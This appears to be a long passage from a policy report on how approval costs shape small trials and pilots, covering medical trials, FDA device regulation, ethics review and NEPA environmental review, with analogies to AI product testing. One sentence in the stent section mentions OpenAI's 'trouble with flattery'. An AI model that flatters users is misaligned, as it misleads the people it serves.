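Most trials in the American trial registry are small, which suggests that the cost of permission has not eliminated small trials. Califf and colleagues (2012), in *Characteristics of Clinical Trials Registered in ClinicalTrials.gov, 2007-2010*, found that 62 percent of the trials registered in those years planned for or enrolled 100 people or fewer. Completed trials had a median of 58 participants. Most trials registered since then have also been small.

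This rules out only the crudest version of the claim. The registry includes many trials outside the United States, as well as trials of surgery, exercise and counselling, which usually need no permission from a drug regulator. It also cannot include trials that nobody ran. A fixed approval cost does not change the best size of a single trial, so the trials that did run could be as small as ever even if the cost had stopped half of those planned.

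COVID-19 showed how little a large number of small trials can achieve. Researchers around the world started thousands of treatment trials in 2020, often with expedited approval. Bugin and Woodcock (2021), two American health officials, looked at these in *Trends in COVID-19 therapeutic clinical trials* and found that only about 5 percent of trial arms were both randomised and large enough to give a useful answer. (An arm is a group of participants who all get the same treatment.)

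Britain's RECOVERY trial was an exception. It enrolled its first patient in March 2020, nine days after its organisers drafted the protocol, and had more than 10,000 patients within about two months. Regulators and ethics reviewers approved it in days under laws that still derived from the 2004 directive. Meeting the same legal requirements could evidently take a sponsor a week or several months, depending on how much the authorities wanted the trial.

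In June, RECOVERY showed that the cheap steroid dexamethasone saved lives. Among hospital patients, 22.9 percent of those who got it died within 28 days, compared with 25.7 percent of those who did not. A trial needs about 3,700 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size. A trial with 50 in each group would have about a 5 percent chance of showing the benefit. The effect was much larger among patients on ventilators, where about 240 per group would have been enough.

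RECOVERY also spread its approval costs. It compared several drugs under one protocol and could add others by amendment, so new comparisons did not need new trials. Hundreds of separate hospital trials would have incurred the fixed cost hundreds of times and produced less information. For questions about modest effects, then, a fixed cost that leads researchers to combine their trials could do some good, but it isn't much help to a company trying to find out whether an untested product has an obvious fault.

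### Why an experiment needs permission when a rollout does not

Most research on people also needs approval from an ethics committee. The committee reviews the protocol to judge whether the risks are reasonable given what the study might show, and checks how the researchers will recruit people and obtain consent. In the United States, this requirement applies to federally funded research and to trials under the FDA's authority. Many low-risk studies are exempt or get a quicker review.

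Research triggers the review. The federal rules define research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A hospital is not doing research if it changes a procedure for every patient because its managers think the new one is better. It is probably doing research if it gives the new procedure to half of its patients, compares the results and plans to publish them.

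A project in Michigan ran into this problem. More than 100 intensive care units adopted a short checklist for inserting catheters into large veins, with reminders such as washing hands and cleaning the patient's skin. Bloodstream infections fell by as much as two-thirds. In 2007, after the results had appeared, the federal office that protects research subjects decided that the project was research and had not been through proper ethics review. Data collection stopped for a time. Early in 2008 the office relented and explained that hospitals could use the checklist for every patient as ordinary care, without asking a committee, as long as they were not studying it.

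There are good reasons to be stricter with research. In the Tuskegee study, American government doctors left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to see how the disease progressed. A researcher may want knowledge that benefits other people more than the participants, while a doctor is at least supposed to act for the patient. But this difference in motive is a weaker argument for strictness when the alternative to a trial is a direct launch, especially if a company's product managers are in charge.

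AI companies mostly escape ethics review when they test their own products with their own money, but they are less likely to escape it if they work with a university or publish. For a week in 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether their friends' emotions affected theirs. Cornell University's ethics committee decided that it did not need to review the work of the Cornell researchers involved, because Facebook had collected the data itself. Facebook changed its feed all the time without telling anyone how the changes affected people, but this paper caused a public outcry when it came out in 2014. The outcry gave other companies an obvious reason to keep their experiments quiet.

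In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants to test whether people object more to experiments than to untested policies. In one scenario, based on the Michigan checklist, some participants read about a hospital director who had safety instructions printed on doctors' badges, some about one who put them on posters, and some about one who randomly assigned patients to either policy to see which worked better. People tended to find either policy acceptable but the comparison less so. The pattern held in several other areas, including the design of self-driving cars.

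Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn replied that averages could produce this result even if nobody disliked experiments. Suppose one person rates the badges 5 out of 5 and the posters 2, and another rates them the other way round. Each policy averages 3.5. If both people judge an experiment by the treatment they like less, the experiment averages 2, even though each person objects to one of the treatments and not to randomisation.

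Meyer's group then asked the same people to rate both policies and the experiment. A substantial number rated the experiment below the policy they liked less, which the arithmetic cannot explain. Mazar, Elbaek and Mitkidis (2023) ran further tests and stated their conclusion in their title, *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*. These results probably mean that some people dislike some experiments, and that the wording and setting matter a good deal.

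The average may not matter much to a company deciding whether to run a visible trial. A few thousand angry users can make a randomised test embarrassing, and the company can avoid that by launching the new version to everyone and calling it an update.

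## Medical devices and the return of small first studies

A company with a new medical device needs one permission to test it on patients in the United States and another to sell it. The FDA has made each of these easier to get for some devices, at different times, so the effects of easing approval for trials and for sale can be studied separately.

### Permission to test and permission to sell

Since 1976, the rules for selling a device have depended on its class.

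| Class | Example | What the maker usually needs before selling | Share of FDA product codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (low risk) | Tongue depressor | Registration of its facility | 41% |
| II (moderate risk) | Daily-wear soft contact lens | FDA clearance, by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale | 56% |
| III (high or unknown risk) | Coronary stent, a mesh tube that holds open an artery of the heart | FDA approval, generally based on clinical trials | 2% |

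In *Regulating the Innovators* (2025), the economist Parker Rogers cites average costs of $24 million for getting a Class II device through the FDA and $75 million for a Class III device. Both figures come from a 2010 survey in which 204 firms, most of them early-stage, reported their own costs. Firms with a grievance against the FDA may have been more likely to respond. The largest part of the $75 million is the cost of the main clinical trial, which grows with the number of patients, so most of that sum is not a fixed approval cost. A careful company would also spend some of it even without a regulator.

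The rules for testing a device depend on the study's risk. According to the FDA's *IDE Approval Process*, a sponsor whose study poses a significant risk to patients must apply to the agency and to an ethics board for each hospital. The FDA's permission is called an investigational device exemption (IDE) because it exempts the device from the rules for products on sale. If the FDA does not object within 30 days, the application counts as approved.

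A sponsor with this permission may not promote the device, sell it commercially or prolong the study. Richardson-Merrell's distribution of thalidomide to more than 1,200 doctors shows why a regulator might want to keep a field trial from growing into a product launch.

### When the FDA made selling easier

The FDA sometimes moves a type of device to a lower class after years of experience with it. Rogers compiled all such moves from 1980 to 2015 and studied two groups. In the first, the FDA moved 12 types of device from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, including soft contact lenses, digital mammography systems and machines that break up kidney stones with shock waves. In the second, it moved a larger number of low-risk types from Class II to Class I in 1996 and 1998.

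Rogers left out moves that companies had petitioned for. Patents for those devices jumped in the year of the announcement, which suggests that companies petitioned when they already had something to sell. Moves that the FDA initiated were harder to predict. The FDA took about ten years to move contact lenses, partly because the evidence for moving them was in manufacturers' confidential applications.

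Rogers used difference-in-differences to estimate the effect of a move. Suppose patents for one type of device rise by 15 a year after the FDA moves it, while patents for similar devices that stay put rise by 5. Rogers would attribute the difference, 10 patents a year, to the move. Because the FDA moved devices in different years, Rogers made a separate comparison for each move and "stacked" them into one estimate. This avoids the known error of using a device that has already changed class as the baseline for a later one.

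The choice of comparison devices matters, so Rogers tried three groups. The first contained devices with similar numbers of patents and submissions in the previous five years, the second devices for similar ailments, and the third devices that the FDA moved only after the study period. Rogers preferred the first group, which gives the following results for moves from Class III to Class II.

| Outcome, per type of device per year | Before the move | Estimated change | Percentage change |
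|---|---|---|---|
| Patents filed | 8.25 | +11.6 | +140% |
| New devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 | +3.0 | +315% |
| Firms submitting a device for the first time | 0.07 | +0.42 | +600% |
| Established firms entering this type of device | 0.28 | +1.4 | +490% |

The percentages are large partly because the starting numbers are tiny. A 600 percent increase in new firms means that a type of device went from attracting one about every 14 years to one every two years. That still matters to people waiting for a better device, such as a contact lens. The increase was also largest among the firms that regulation probably hinders most. Submissions rose by about 850 percent among firms with the least experience of FDA review and by about 50 percent among those with the most. Few of the new entrants seem to have been subsidiaries of older companies. Rogers found only one in a sample of 20 new makers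 of spinal implants.

The evidence that the moves caused these changes is fairly good. Patents and submissions followed similar trends in the moved and comparison devices for a decade before the moves, and comparisons with all three groups showed increases. But 12 types of device is a small sample. When Rogers counted only patents that an AI model identified as describing medical devices, the increase in patents was about a third smaller, perhaps because the original count included related technologies such as drugs.

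Moves from Class II to Class I had weaker effects on invention. Patents rose by about 60 percent, but the increase was not statistically significant with the preferred comparison group. The clearest change was in prices. Rogers reports a 32 percent fall in the price of outpatient procedures that use the devices, but this figure is on a logarithmic scale and corresponds to a fall of about 27 percent. The estimate covers only 15 types of device, which an AI model matched to procedures. When professional medical coders did the matching, the fall was about 13 percent. Moves from Class III to Class II had no clear effect on prices.

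None of these outcomes measures the number of trials. A patent can come from laboratory work, and a submission is a request to sell a device. Submissions also jumped as soon as the new rules applied, too quickly for most of the devices to have been new inventions. Some were probably products that companies had put aside because approval was too expensive, or that they already sold in Europe.

The moves from Class III to Class II may even have reduced the number of trials. Makers of Class III devices generally need clinical trials, while only a small share of Class II submissions include any clinical data. If a type of device went from one submission a year, supported by a trial, to four submissions mostly without one, the share of launches preceded by a field trial fell. In the two-step model, the FDA had lowered the charge on the launch and largely removed the requirement for a trial, both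 of which make a direct launch more attractive. That may be a sensible result for contact lenses, which millions of people had already worn, but it would be worrying for a new kind of AI product.

### Safety and lawsuits

Rogers concludes that severe adverse events did not increase, which is a generous reading of the results for moves from Class III to Class II. With the preferred comparison group, reports of patients going to hospital rose by about three a year for each type of device, from a baseline of one every four years, a statistically significant increase. Estimates from the other two comparison groups were about as large but too imprecise to be significant. Wider use of the devices could explain some or all of the rise, but Rogers had data on use for only three of the 12 types, too few to check.

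After devices moved from Class II to Class I and the FDA stopped reviewing them, reports of hospitalisation were 61 to 71 percent lower than would be expected from the comparison devices. Rogers attributes this to their makers becoming easier to sue. In the 1990s, FDA clearance often protected makers of Class II devices against lawsuits over injuries. Without clearance to cite in their defence, makers of Class I devices had more reason to prevent injuries.

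This resembles the case in the two-step model where courts make a sponsor pay for the full harm of a bad launch. It also has the same weakness, because a small company can go bankrupt instead of paying. Consistent with this, Rogers found that larger firms became much more likely to file patents that mentioned safety, while smaller firms responded less. In 2015, the FDA stopped reviewing more than 200 other types of Class II devices. Most of their makers could already be sued, and reports of serious harm to patients did not change significantly.

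The timing complicates this explanation, because the Supreme Court weakened the protection for Class II devices in general in 1996, the year of the first large group of moves. Makers whose devices stayed in Class II therefore also became easier to sue, though perhaps not to the same extent.

Fiedler pointed out another problem with 1996 in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, a set of slides on an earlier version of the study. The FDA's database of adverse events began to include reports from manufacturers that year, after adding other sources earlier in the decade. Before the moves, the database contained so few reports that the moved and comparison devices could look alike even if one group was more dangerous. Afterwards, a surge in reports about the comparison devices could make harm from the moved devices appear to fall. The estimates fit this pattern. Reports of hospitalisation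 fell by 1.8 a year relative to the comparison devices, but there had been only 0.14 a year to begin with, so most of the difference must come from growth in reports about the comparison devices.

Rogers replies in an appendix that reports from sources other than manufacturers also fell. Recalls of the moved devices fell by about half relative to the comparison group, but the decline started only about seven years after the moves. The recall data begin in 2000, so they cannot show whether the two groups were alike before 1996. Together, these findings are reasonable evidence that the moves to Class I did no great harm, and weaker evidence that they made devices safer.

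Fiedler also doubted that the Class III results would apply to other Class III devices, because the FDA chose to move types that were unlike the rest. Rogers's analysis by device age supports this caution. Moving a device from Class III to Class II tended to increase the share of its adverse events that were serious if it had been in use for less than about 30 years, and to reduce that share if it was older. For moves to Class I, the dividing line was about 63 years. The 30-year figure comes from fewer than 30 types of device and could easily be off by a decade, but AI assistants have been in use for far less time than that.

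### The first maker waits longest

The FDA also takes longer to review a new type of device for the first company to apply. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that pioneers spent 34 percent longer (7.2 months) in review than the companies that followed them. By her rough calculation, a delay that long costs the company at least 7 percent of what it spends bringing a high-risk device to market. The data cover 847 approvals from 1977 to 2007, across 249 product codes, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015). Earlier studies of drugs had instead found an advantage for companies that came first.

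Approval times seemed to depend on whether anyone knew which evidence the FDA wanted, and had little to do with how new the technology was. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that Stern looked at nine devices for which the FDA had published guidance on what an application should contain and how it would be evaluated. Approval times for later applicants fell by about 40 percent, or 6.1 months. Nine devices are too few to settle the matter, but unlike many ways to shorten reviews, publishing guidance doesn't require the regulator to accept weaker evidence.

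Small firms were less often pioneers. The share of firms short of money was 25 to 52 percent lower among pioneers than among followers. Stern considers this consistent with the longer wait being harder on such firms, though they might also avoid going first because inventing a new type of device is expensive. If the wait is the cause, companies with no older product to support them through it are the most likely to give up.

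These delays come after a company has its trial results, so, like the FDA's fees for drug applications, they give it no reason to skip a trial.

### What doctors learned from American trials

The case for demanding more evidence comes from a comparison of coronary stents in the United States and the European Union between 2004 and 2013. The FDA required makers to show that a stent was safe and effective, which often meant a large randomised trial. In Europe, private certification bodies checked only its safety performance. For *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2015) collected monthly prices and sales from many hospitals in both regions, along with the results of published trials.

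On average, European doctors could choose among 39 stents and American doctors among 11, and stents that reached both markets came to Europe ten months earlier. Four-fifths of the European products never reached the United States, but those products made up only 23 percent of the stents European doctors used.

Americans had better evidence about stents. Researchers had published a trial for 85 percent of the stents with FDA approval but only 20 percent of those sold in Europe alone, and the trials of FDA-approved stents had 4.7 times as many participants. Some of that gap may be due to companies publishing good results more readily than bad ones. But European makers are unlikely to have run most of the missing trials without publishing them, so the American requirement very probably led companies to run trials they would otherwise have skipped.

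Grennan and Town studied whether the additional trials taught doctors anything. They compared stents sold in Europe while their makers ran trials for the FDA with stents sold there without any American trial. If doctors are unsure how good a stent is, the amount they use will fluctuate as they try it and change their minds. At first, use of the two groups fluctuated about equally. Use of the stents in American trials then rose and became steadier, while use of the others did neither.

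That pattern could have another cause, since the stents that companies chose for American trials were better on average from the start. Grennan and Town also considered two other explanations, the ordinary spread of a new product and the possibility that a trial is merely a sign of the maker's confidence. They judged that learning from the trials explained the pattern best, and estimated that European doctors learned practically nothing from using the stents.

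The last result is the most relevant to AI. Hospitals learned almost nothing about which stents were better from years of sales to a large market, because nobody systematically recorded which patients got which stent and how they fared. A launch exposes people to something uncertain, as an experiment does, but it reveals little unless someone records the right results. AI companies record far more about their users than European hospitals recorded about stents, but OpenAI's trouble with flattery shows that they can record the wrong things.

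In Grennan and Town's model, requiring trials at least six months longer in Europe would have raised the total benefit to patients, hospitals and device makers by 5 to 8 percent. The American requirements were statistically indistinguishable from the best possible policy. If hospitals could have learned as much after launch as from trials before it, at no additional cost, the gain would have been 19 percent, so good monitoring might have been worth more than longer trials.

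These calculations take the invention of each stent as given. If stricter rules discourage companies from inventing devices, as Rogers's results suggest, then the American policy looks better in the model than it was. In a post for LSE Business Review, Grennan and Town advised care in extending the results beyond stents. The two studies are easier to reconcile than they first appear, because the stent was an expensive, quickly improving product on which lives depended, while Rogers's devices were mostly familiar ones.

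Hollis reports in *FDA Device Regulations* that Grennan and Town could not explain why European makers did not voluntarily run more trials when buyers would gain so much from them. They suspected that a trial was worth less to the company than to the public. For instance, the maker of a mediocre stent might not want buyers to learn that it was mediocre.

### How first studies came back to the United States

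Stent makers paid for large trials because they couldn't sell stents in the United States without them. Small early studies are easier to move abroad, and by the end of the 2000s many had moved. Dorothy Abel, who helped lead the FDA's later effort to bring them back, and Aditi Upadhye describe the change in Endovascular Today. In the 1990s and early 2000s, makers of grafts for repairing the aorta began nearly all their first studies in the United States or ran them there alongside studies elsewhere. After that, it became normal to test new devices on patients in other countries first.

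The wait for permission was one reason. Two FDA officials acknowledged in a blog post, quoted in MD+DI's *Getting IDE Approval Is Now Quicker than Ever*, that waits of a year or more to begin a trial had not been uncommon. The law gave the FDA only 30 days to answer, but the agency could answer with objections, and the company's response then started a new 30-day review. In fiscal year 2011, only 14.8 percent of device trials got full approval within two rounds of review.

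The FDA published draft guidance in November 2011, tried it out on nine projects and issued the final version in October 2013. The guidance concerned the early feasibility study, a small first clinical study of a device whose design is not yet final. It changed what the FDA expected from a sponsor in several ways:

- The sponsor could put off some laboratory and animal tests until the design was settled, if they would reveal little about basic safety.
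- The sponsor could expect to change the device or the study plan along the way, with quicker procedures for approving the changes.
- In return, the sponsor had to watch patients more closely and report to the FDA more often.

Postponing tests directly reduces the fixed approval cost of a small trial. If a company spends a year testing a prototype's durability in the laboratory and the first three patients then show that the shape is wrong, much of that work is wasted. The sponsor can also move to a larger trial by amending its existing permission instead of starting a new application.

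Meanwhile, the FDA changed how it handled applications for all device trials. It appointed a clinical trials director, who reviewed repeated refusals. When the agency refused an application, it offered the sponsor a call within ten days to explain why. The median time to full approval fell quickly.

| Financial year | Median days to full approval, all device trials |
|---|---|
| 2011 | 442 |
| 2013 | 215 |
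| 2014 | 101 |
| 2015 | 30 |

The first three figures come from the FDA's Owen Faris, in *Strengthening the Medical Device Clinical Trial Enterprise*, and the last from Mezher (2016), in *CDRH Develops 'Regulatory Toolkit' to Promote Device Innovation*. The figures include the time sponsors took to answer objections, so better applications would shorten the wait even if reviewers worked no faster.

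The new guidance cannot explain the whole fall. More than half of it came by the end of the 2013 financial year, and the FDA issued the final version the following month. In the transcript of an FDA webinar (2015), Faris attributed much of the early improvement to a change in the law in 2012, and most of the improvement in 2014 to the agency's own efforts. The 442 days also overstate how long the FDA kept some sponsors from starting, because they had conditional approval earlier and could legally begin then, although Faris said that many ethics boards would not let them.

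Sponsors seem to have responded. The FDA fully or conditionally approved 165 device trials in 2015, the most since 2002, according to Mezher. National Law Review reports 50 percent more applications for early feasibility studies in the first nine months of that financial year than in 2013, and twice as many approvals. Part of the increase in approvals therefore came from the FDA approving a larger share of applications.

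Since the 2017 financial year, the FDA has approved about 60 early feasibility studies a year. More than 4,000 people have taken part, an average of fewer than ten per study. This is the clearest example so far of a regulator accommodating very small trials and sponsors then running them. But the FDA did not track early studies separately before the programme, so nobody knows how many of the 60 happen because of it. Some sponsors would otherwise have run the same study under another name or in another country.

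A study of ten patients can reveal only common problems. If a fault affects one patient in five, there is an 89 percent chance that it will appear at least once in the study. If none of the ten comes to harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 26 percent. These studies help engineers improve a design, but a company still needs a larger trial to show that a high-risk device is safe.

About 10 percent of early feasibility studies approved from 2014 to 2017 had led to a larger trial when researchers looked, according to a study cited in *Pre-market clinical investigation approval pathways and the role of Early Feasibility Studies* (Banks, Buzelli and colleagues, 2026). Some companies may still have been working on the device, or have run out of money. Others presumably learned that the device did not work, which is bad for the company but a good result for everyone else.

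### The wait after approval

After the FDA cut its median wait to 30 days, hospitals became the main source of delay. *Early Feasibility Studies Metrics Collection 2017 and 2019* reports data that sponsors shared with the Medical Device Innovation Consortium, a partnership of government and industry. In 2017, ethics approval, hospital contracts and enrolment of the first patient each took more than 60 days. Hospitals took an average of 320 days to enrol a patient after receiving the study documents.

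By 2019 the average had fallen to about eight months, still twice the consortium's target. That figure comes from only nine studies at 60 hospitals, but it is consistent with the European experience after 2004, when drug regulators met their deadlines while trials took longer to start. A hospital's lawyers may need as long to agree who pays for an injury in a study of ten patients as in one of 1,000, so their negotiation is also a fixed cost of running a trial, even though no regulator charges it.

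Abel and Upadhye add that some FDA reviewers still ask for as much testing before an early feasibility study as before a large trial. They also concede that there is no clear evidence that the programme makes later approval more predictable. A company considering a small first study can therefore expect to learn about its device, but cannot easily tell what it will gain with the regulator.

### Europe without a separate route

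The EU's current device regulation, which has applied since 2021, mentions feasibility and pilot studies but gives them no procedure of their own. Banks and colleagues searched the research literature for any country with a dedicated programme like the FDA's and found none. Approval in Europe can take as little as 55 days if the authorities have no questions, but they often do, and sponsors have no formal way to settle them before applying. National authorities also differ in their procedures, and hospitals in different countries require different insurance.

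Changing the device during a study is also harder in Europe, where a sponsor generally has to make another submission for a substantial change, while the American programme allows for such changes. This difference matters more for a first study than for a later one, because the purpose of a first study is to find out what to change. If each improvement requires another submission, the sponsor has a reason to save up several and test them together, as in the earlier bundling model. The FDA also lets makers of AI devices agree some future changes in advance.

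Banks and colleagues cite a count of early feasibility studies that rose from about 9 in 2013 to a peak of 30 in 2021, with more than 73 percent of them in the United States. The count is well below the FDA's 60 approvals a year, so it evidently misses many studies. It may also exaggerate the American lead, because "early feasibility study" is an FDA category and a European doctor might call the same kind of study a pilot. Still, the United States appears to have replaced Europe as the preferred place for first studies. Companies once took new devices to Europe because its rules were lighter, but European researchers now worry about losing first studies to the United States.

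The FDA was already approving about 60 of these studies a year by 2017, four years before the new European regulation applied, so Europe's stricter rules are unlikely to explain the initial growth, though they may have helped sustain it. According to a 2026 review, *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, the evidence that delays under the new regulation reduce innovation came largely from companies' own reports until recently.

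### Studies that only an ethics board approves

Sponsors of many device trials do not have to apply to the FDA. If a study poses no significant risk, approval from the hospital's ethics board is enough. The FDA's examples of devices that qualify include most daily-wear contact lenses, ultrasonic dental scalers and Foley catheters, which drain the bladder.

The sponsor makes the first judgement about risk and explains it to the ethics board. If the board agrees that the risk is not significant and approves the study, the FDA treats the study as having permission. If the board thinks the risk is significant, the sponsor must tell the FDA within five working days. A sponsor that is unsure can ask the FDA to decide in advance. Patients must still give informed consent, and the sponsor must monitor the study and keep records. The sponsor may not use the study for test marketing.

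This route is lighter than a notification scheme because the sponsor does not have to tell the regulator about the study. It also separates the risk of the trial from the class of the product. Some sutures, for example, are in Class II, but the FDA lists sutures among the devices that pose a significant risk in a study. A rule for AI could make the same distinction and regulate a supervised trial with 500 volunteers more lightly than a launch of the same assistant.

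The arrangement has two drawbacks. Sponsors have an incentive to call their own studies low-risk, and an ethics board may lack the expertise to contradict them. The FDA also receives no applications for these studies, so its count of approved trials leaves them out. If the agency persuaded more sponsors that their studies were low-risk, its count would fall even if sponsors were running more device trials.

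Some tests are exempt even from the rules for low-risk studies. The maker of a device already on sale can ask users which of two versions they prefer, or try out a modification, if the test puts nobody at risk and is not meant to determine safety or effectiveness. The company can ask nurses whether they like a new handle without applying for an investigational device exemption, but the exemption from the low-risk rules does not cover a test of whether the handle prevents injuries.

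## Environmental review of pilot projects and outdoor experiments

Some low-risk device studies need no application to the FDA, and similar exemptions are even more common in American environmental law. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of an action before they take it. A private project of any size comes under the act if it needs federal land, federal money or a federal permit. The act doesn't require any particular decision, so an agency that has properly studied the damage a mine will do may still approve it.

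### Three levels of review

An agency first decides how closely it needs to look.

| Level | When the agency uses it | Time | Typical cost | Share of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | The action belongs to a class that normally has no significant effect | Days or weeks | Usually low | About 95% |
| Environmental assessment | A significant effect is unlikely, or nobody knows | Legal limit of one year | $5,000 to $200,000 | Under 5% |
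| Environmental impact statement | A significant effect is foreseeable | Legal limit of two years, or three for very complex cases | $250,000 to $2 million | Under 1% |

The shares are estimates by the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the act. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reports them in *National Environmental Policy Act* (2014). Agencies do not routinely count their exclusions and assessments. The cost figures come from a 2003 task force. House Natural Resources Committee Democrats' *Costs, benefits of NEPA reviews tough to pin down* gives the task force's range for assessments.

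Zapatka and Landau (2026), in *NEPA by the Numbers*, analysed 31,508 energy-related reviews and found that 91 percent were categorical exclusions. The share was 96 percent at the Energy Department and 87 percent at the Bureau of Land Management, which manages most federal land in the West. Larger solar projects tended to get closer scrutiny than smaller ones. The data are incomplete for several other agencies.

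Full environmental impact statements take much longer. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) gives a median of 2.2 years for those finished in 2024, down from 3.6 years in 2019, and a median of 2.8 years across 2019 to 2024. These times include pauses in work by the applicant or the agency, so some of that time was not spent on review.

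For most small pilots, the cost of NEPA review falls with the expected harm, unlike the cost of the $2 million examination in the opening example. But it falls in steps, so a pilot that narrowly misses an exclusion needs an assessment. Before the one-year limit, assessments took an average of just over a year at the Energy Department and 18 months at the Forest Service. In more than 41,000 Forest Service decisions from 2004 to 2020, a less rigorous analysis often didn't lead to a faster decision. Thin budgets, staff turnover and slow replies from applicants caused many of the delays.

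### The changes of 2025

In 2025 the Supreme Court and the White House both loosened environmental review requirements. The case, Seven County, concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil from Utah's Uinta Basin. Environmental groups and a Colorado county argued that the federal railway regulator should have studied the additional drilling at one end of the journey and the refining at the other. According to ELR's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), the court ruled 8–0 that the regulator did not have to consider projects separate in time and place from the railway, and that judges owe agencies substantial deference on such questions. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*, a law firm's summary, adds that an approval can stand while the agency corrects a flaw in its review.

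The Council on Environmental Quality also withdrew its regulations on how every agency should apply the National Environmental Policy Act. Its rule, *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025), took effect on April 11, 2025, and the council made the withdrawal final in January 2026. According to the law firm Pillsbury, each agency's own procedures are now the main framework.

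Both changes should make reviews shorter, because agencies have written long studies partly to survive lawsuits. But it is too early to see this in the figures, and review times were already improving up to 2024, before either change. Losing common rules could also add a small fixed cost for a sponsor that has to learn several agencies' procedures.

### The rule against splitting a project

The central regulations required an agency to study connected actions together, for instance when one could not go ahead without the other. Otherwise, an agency could review a highway one mile at a time and might find that no single mile did significant harm. Courts enforced the same idea. In *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), a federal appeals court made the Forest Service study an Idaho logging road together with the timber sales it was meant to serve.

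The rule can apply to a pilot whose only purpose is to prepare for a larger project. The sponsor then has to pay for a study of the full project before it knows whether the pilot will work. Once it has paid, it has no reason to skip the pilot, since one review covers both, but it has lost the chance to test the project cheaply and drop it if the test fails.

Geothermal energy shows the size of that loss. A developer drills to find hot rock or water underground and builds a power plant only if the site is good enough. Levine and Young's *Efforts to Streamline Permitting of Geothermal Projects in the United States* gives typical review times on federal land of 2 months for an exclusion, 10 for an assessment and 25 for a full statement. Suppose half of all sites turn out to be useless and every plant needs a full statement.

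| How the developer applies | Average months of review per site | Months of review for a good site |
|---|---|---|
| One full statement for exploration and plant | 25 | 25 |
| Assessment for exploration, then a full statement | 22.5 | 35 |
| Exclusion for exploration, then a full statement | 14.5 | 27 |

If exploration requires an assessment, separate applications save review time only when more than 40 percent of sites fail. If exploration qualifies for an exclusion, that threshold drops to 8 percent. A developer that is confident about its site will still prefer a single large application, even where the rules allow splitting, because that gets a good site to construction soonest.

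Developers have used both routes. Levine and Young describe some who combined exploration, production drilling and possibly the power plant in one analysis, and calculate that one location could go through six separate reviews, from the first land-use plan to the plant. The anti-splitting rule evidently did not stop agencies from reviewing exploration alone, which is reasonable when nobody knows whether there will be anything to develop.

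The 2025 changes probably make it easier still to review a pilot on its own. Harvard EELP's *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews* reports that the council told agencies in September 2025 to consider only the "proposed action at hand". That guidance is not binding, and Seven County concerned drilling and refining by other companies, so it is less clear how a court would now treat a sponsor that deliberately split up its own project.

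### Geothermal wells and oil wells

Geothermal and oil companies drill on the same federal land under the same agency, but in 2005 Congress gave new exclusions from environmental review only to oil and gas. In principle, this difference is a good test of whether review was suppressing small exploratory projects. If it was, oil companies should have started more of them after 2005, and geothermal companies should not have.

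The test fails because the exclusions mostly covered drilling in places that were already developed or studied. GAO's *Energy Policy Act of 2005* (2009) found that the Bureau of Land Management used them for about 6,100 of the 22,000 drilling permits it approved in fiscal years 2006 to 2008. More than 60 percent of those were for wells in developed fields where a recent plan had foreseen the drilling. Another exclusion covered places where somebody had drilled within the past five years. The exclusion for disturbances of less than five acres could have suited small pilots, but it applied only if the agency had already studied the site. Congress had made it easier to repeat familiar work, much as the FDA did when it moved old types of device to a lower class. A geothermal company exploring an untouched valley would have gained little from these exclusions.

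They also show how a lighter review can go wrong. According to GAO, the bureau did not check these wells for extraordinary circumstances, such as an endangered species at the site, that would rule out an ordinary exclusion. Some offices broke the law by approving several wells in one decision document. GAO later reported that the bureau tried to tighten its practice in 2010, but a court blocked the new instructions the following year because the bureau had not followed rulemaking procedure.

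Geothermal developers had an exclusion for exploration, but it did not cover work that required clearing ground or building a road. A well into the hot reservoir generally needed at least an environmental assessment unless an earlier study covered it. A 2013 bill would have exempted test wells that were no deeper than 2,500 feet, took less than 45 days, and disturbed less than five acres each, not counting land disturbed for access. Neither that bill nor a similar one in 2015 came to a vote.

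The Bureau of Land Management eventually acted without Congress. In January 2025 it exempted wells that confirm a geothermal resource, on sites of up to 20 acres. Before that, according to *BLM takes steps to accelerate geothermal energy development*, a developer needed one review for initial exploration drilling and a second to test the resource fully. The bureau expected the change to save up to a year in some cases. A further exclusion, published in April 2026, covers earlier exploration on up to 10 acres (Federal Register, 2026).

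To justify the second exclusion, the bureau looked at 28 assessments of geothermal exploration, all of which had found no significant impact. It then asked the staff who had prepared these and 20 similar oil and gas assessments whether anything unexpected had happened, and they said nothing had. The staff were judging their own predictions, and the sample was not random. If it had been random, 48 results with no surprises would have put the rate of surprises below about 6 percent, by the rule of three.

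The assessments may also have done some good. An earlier presentation, *Geothermal Development and the Use of Categorical Exclusions*, found the same clean record in 20 assessments, but noted that many of the projects included measures to reduce harm, some of which agencies had required. An exclusion preserves the benefit of those measures only if it requires them, as the 2026 exclusion partly does by making companies restore the land. One member of the public asked the bureau to leave untried methods out of the exclusion. The bureau refused, but said that officials must check each project for highly uncertain effects, which would matter even more for a new kind of AI system.

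Nobody has yet shown that the exclusions led to more exploration. The bureau has used them or similar ones for modest projects, including two surveys described in the Bureau of Land Management's *BLM approves Big Smoky geophysical surveys in central Nevada* (2025). Counting such projects will be difficult because geothermal permitting still runs on paper and has no tracking system, according to a House committee's summary of a new GAO report, published by YubaNet as *Gov Watchdog Finds Geothermal Developers Lack Permitting Tools Oil and Gas Companies* (2026). Congress has since passed a law that should make exploration easier, but big barriers remain, according to Canary Media's *New permitting reform law could boost geothermal power plants*.

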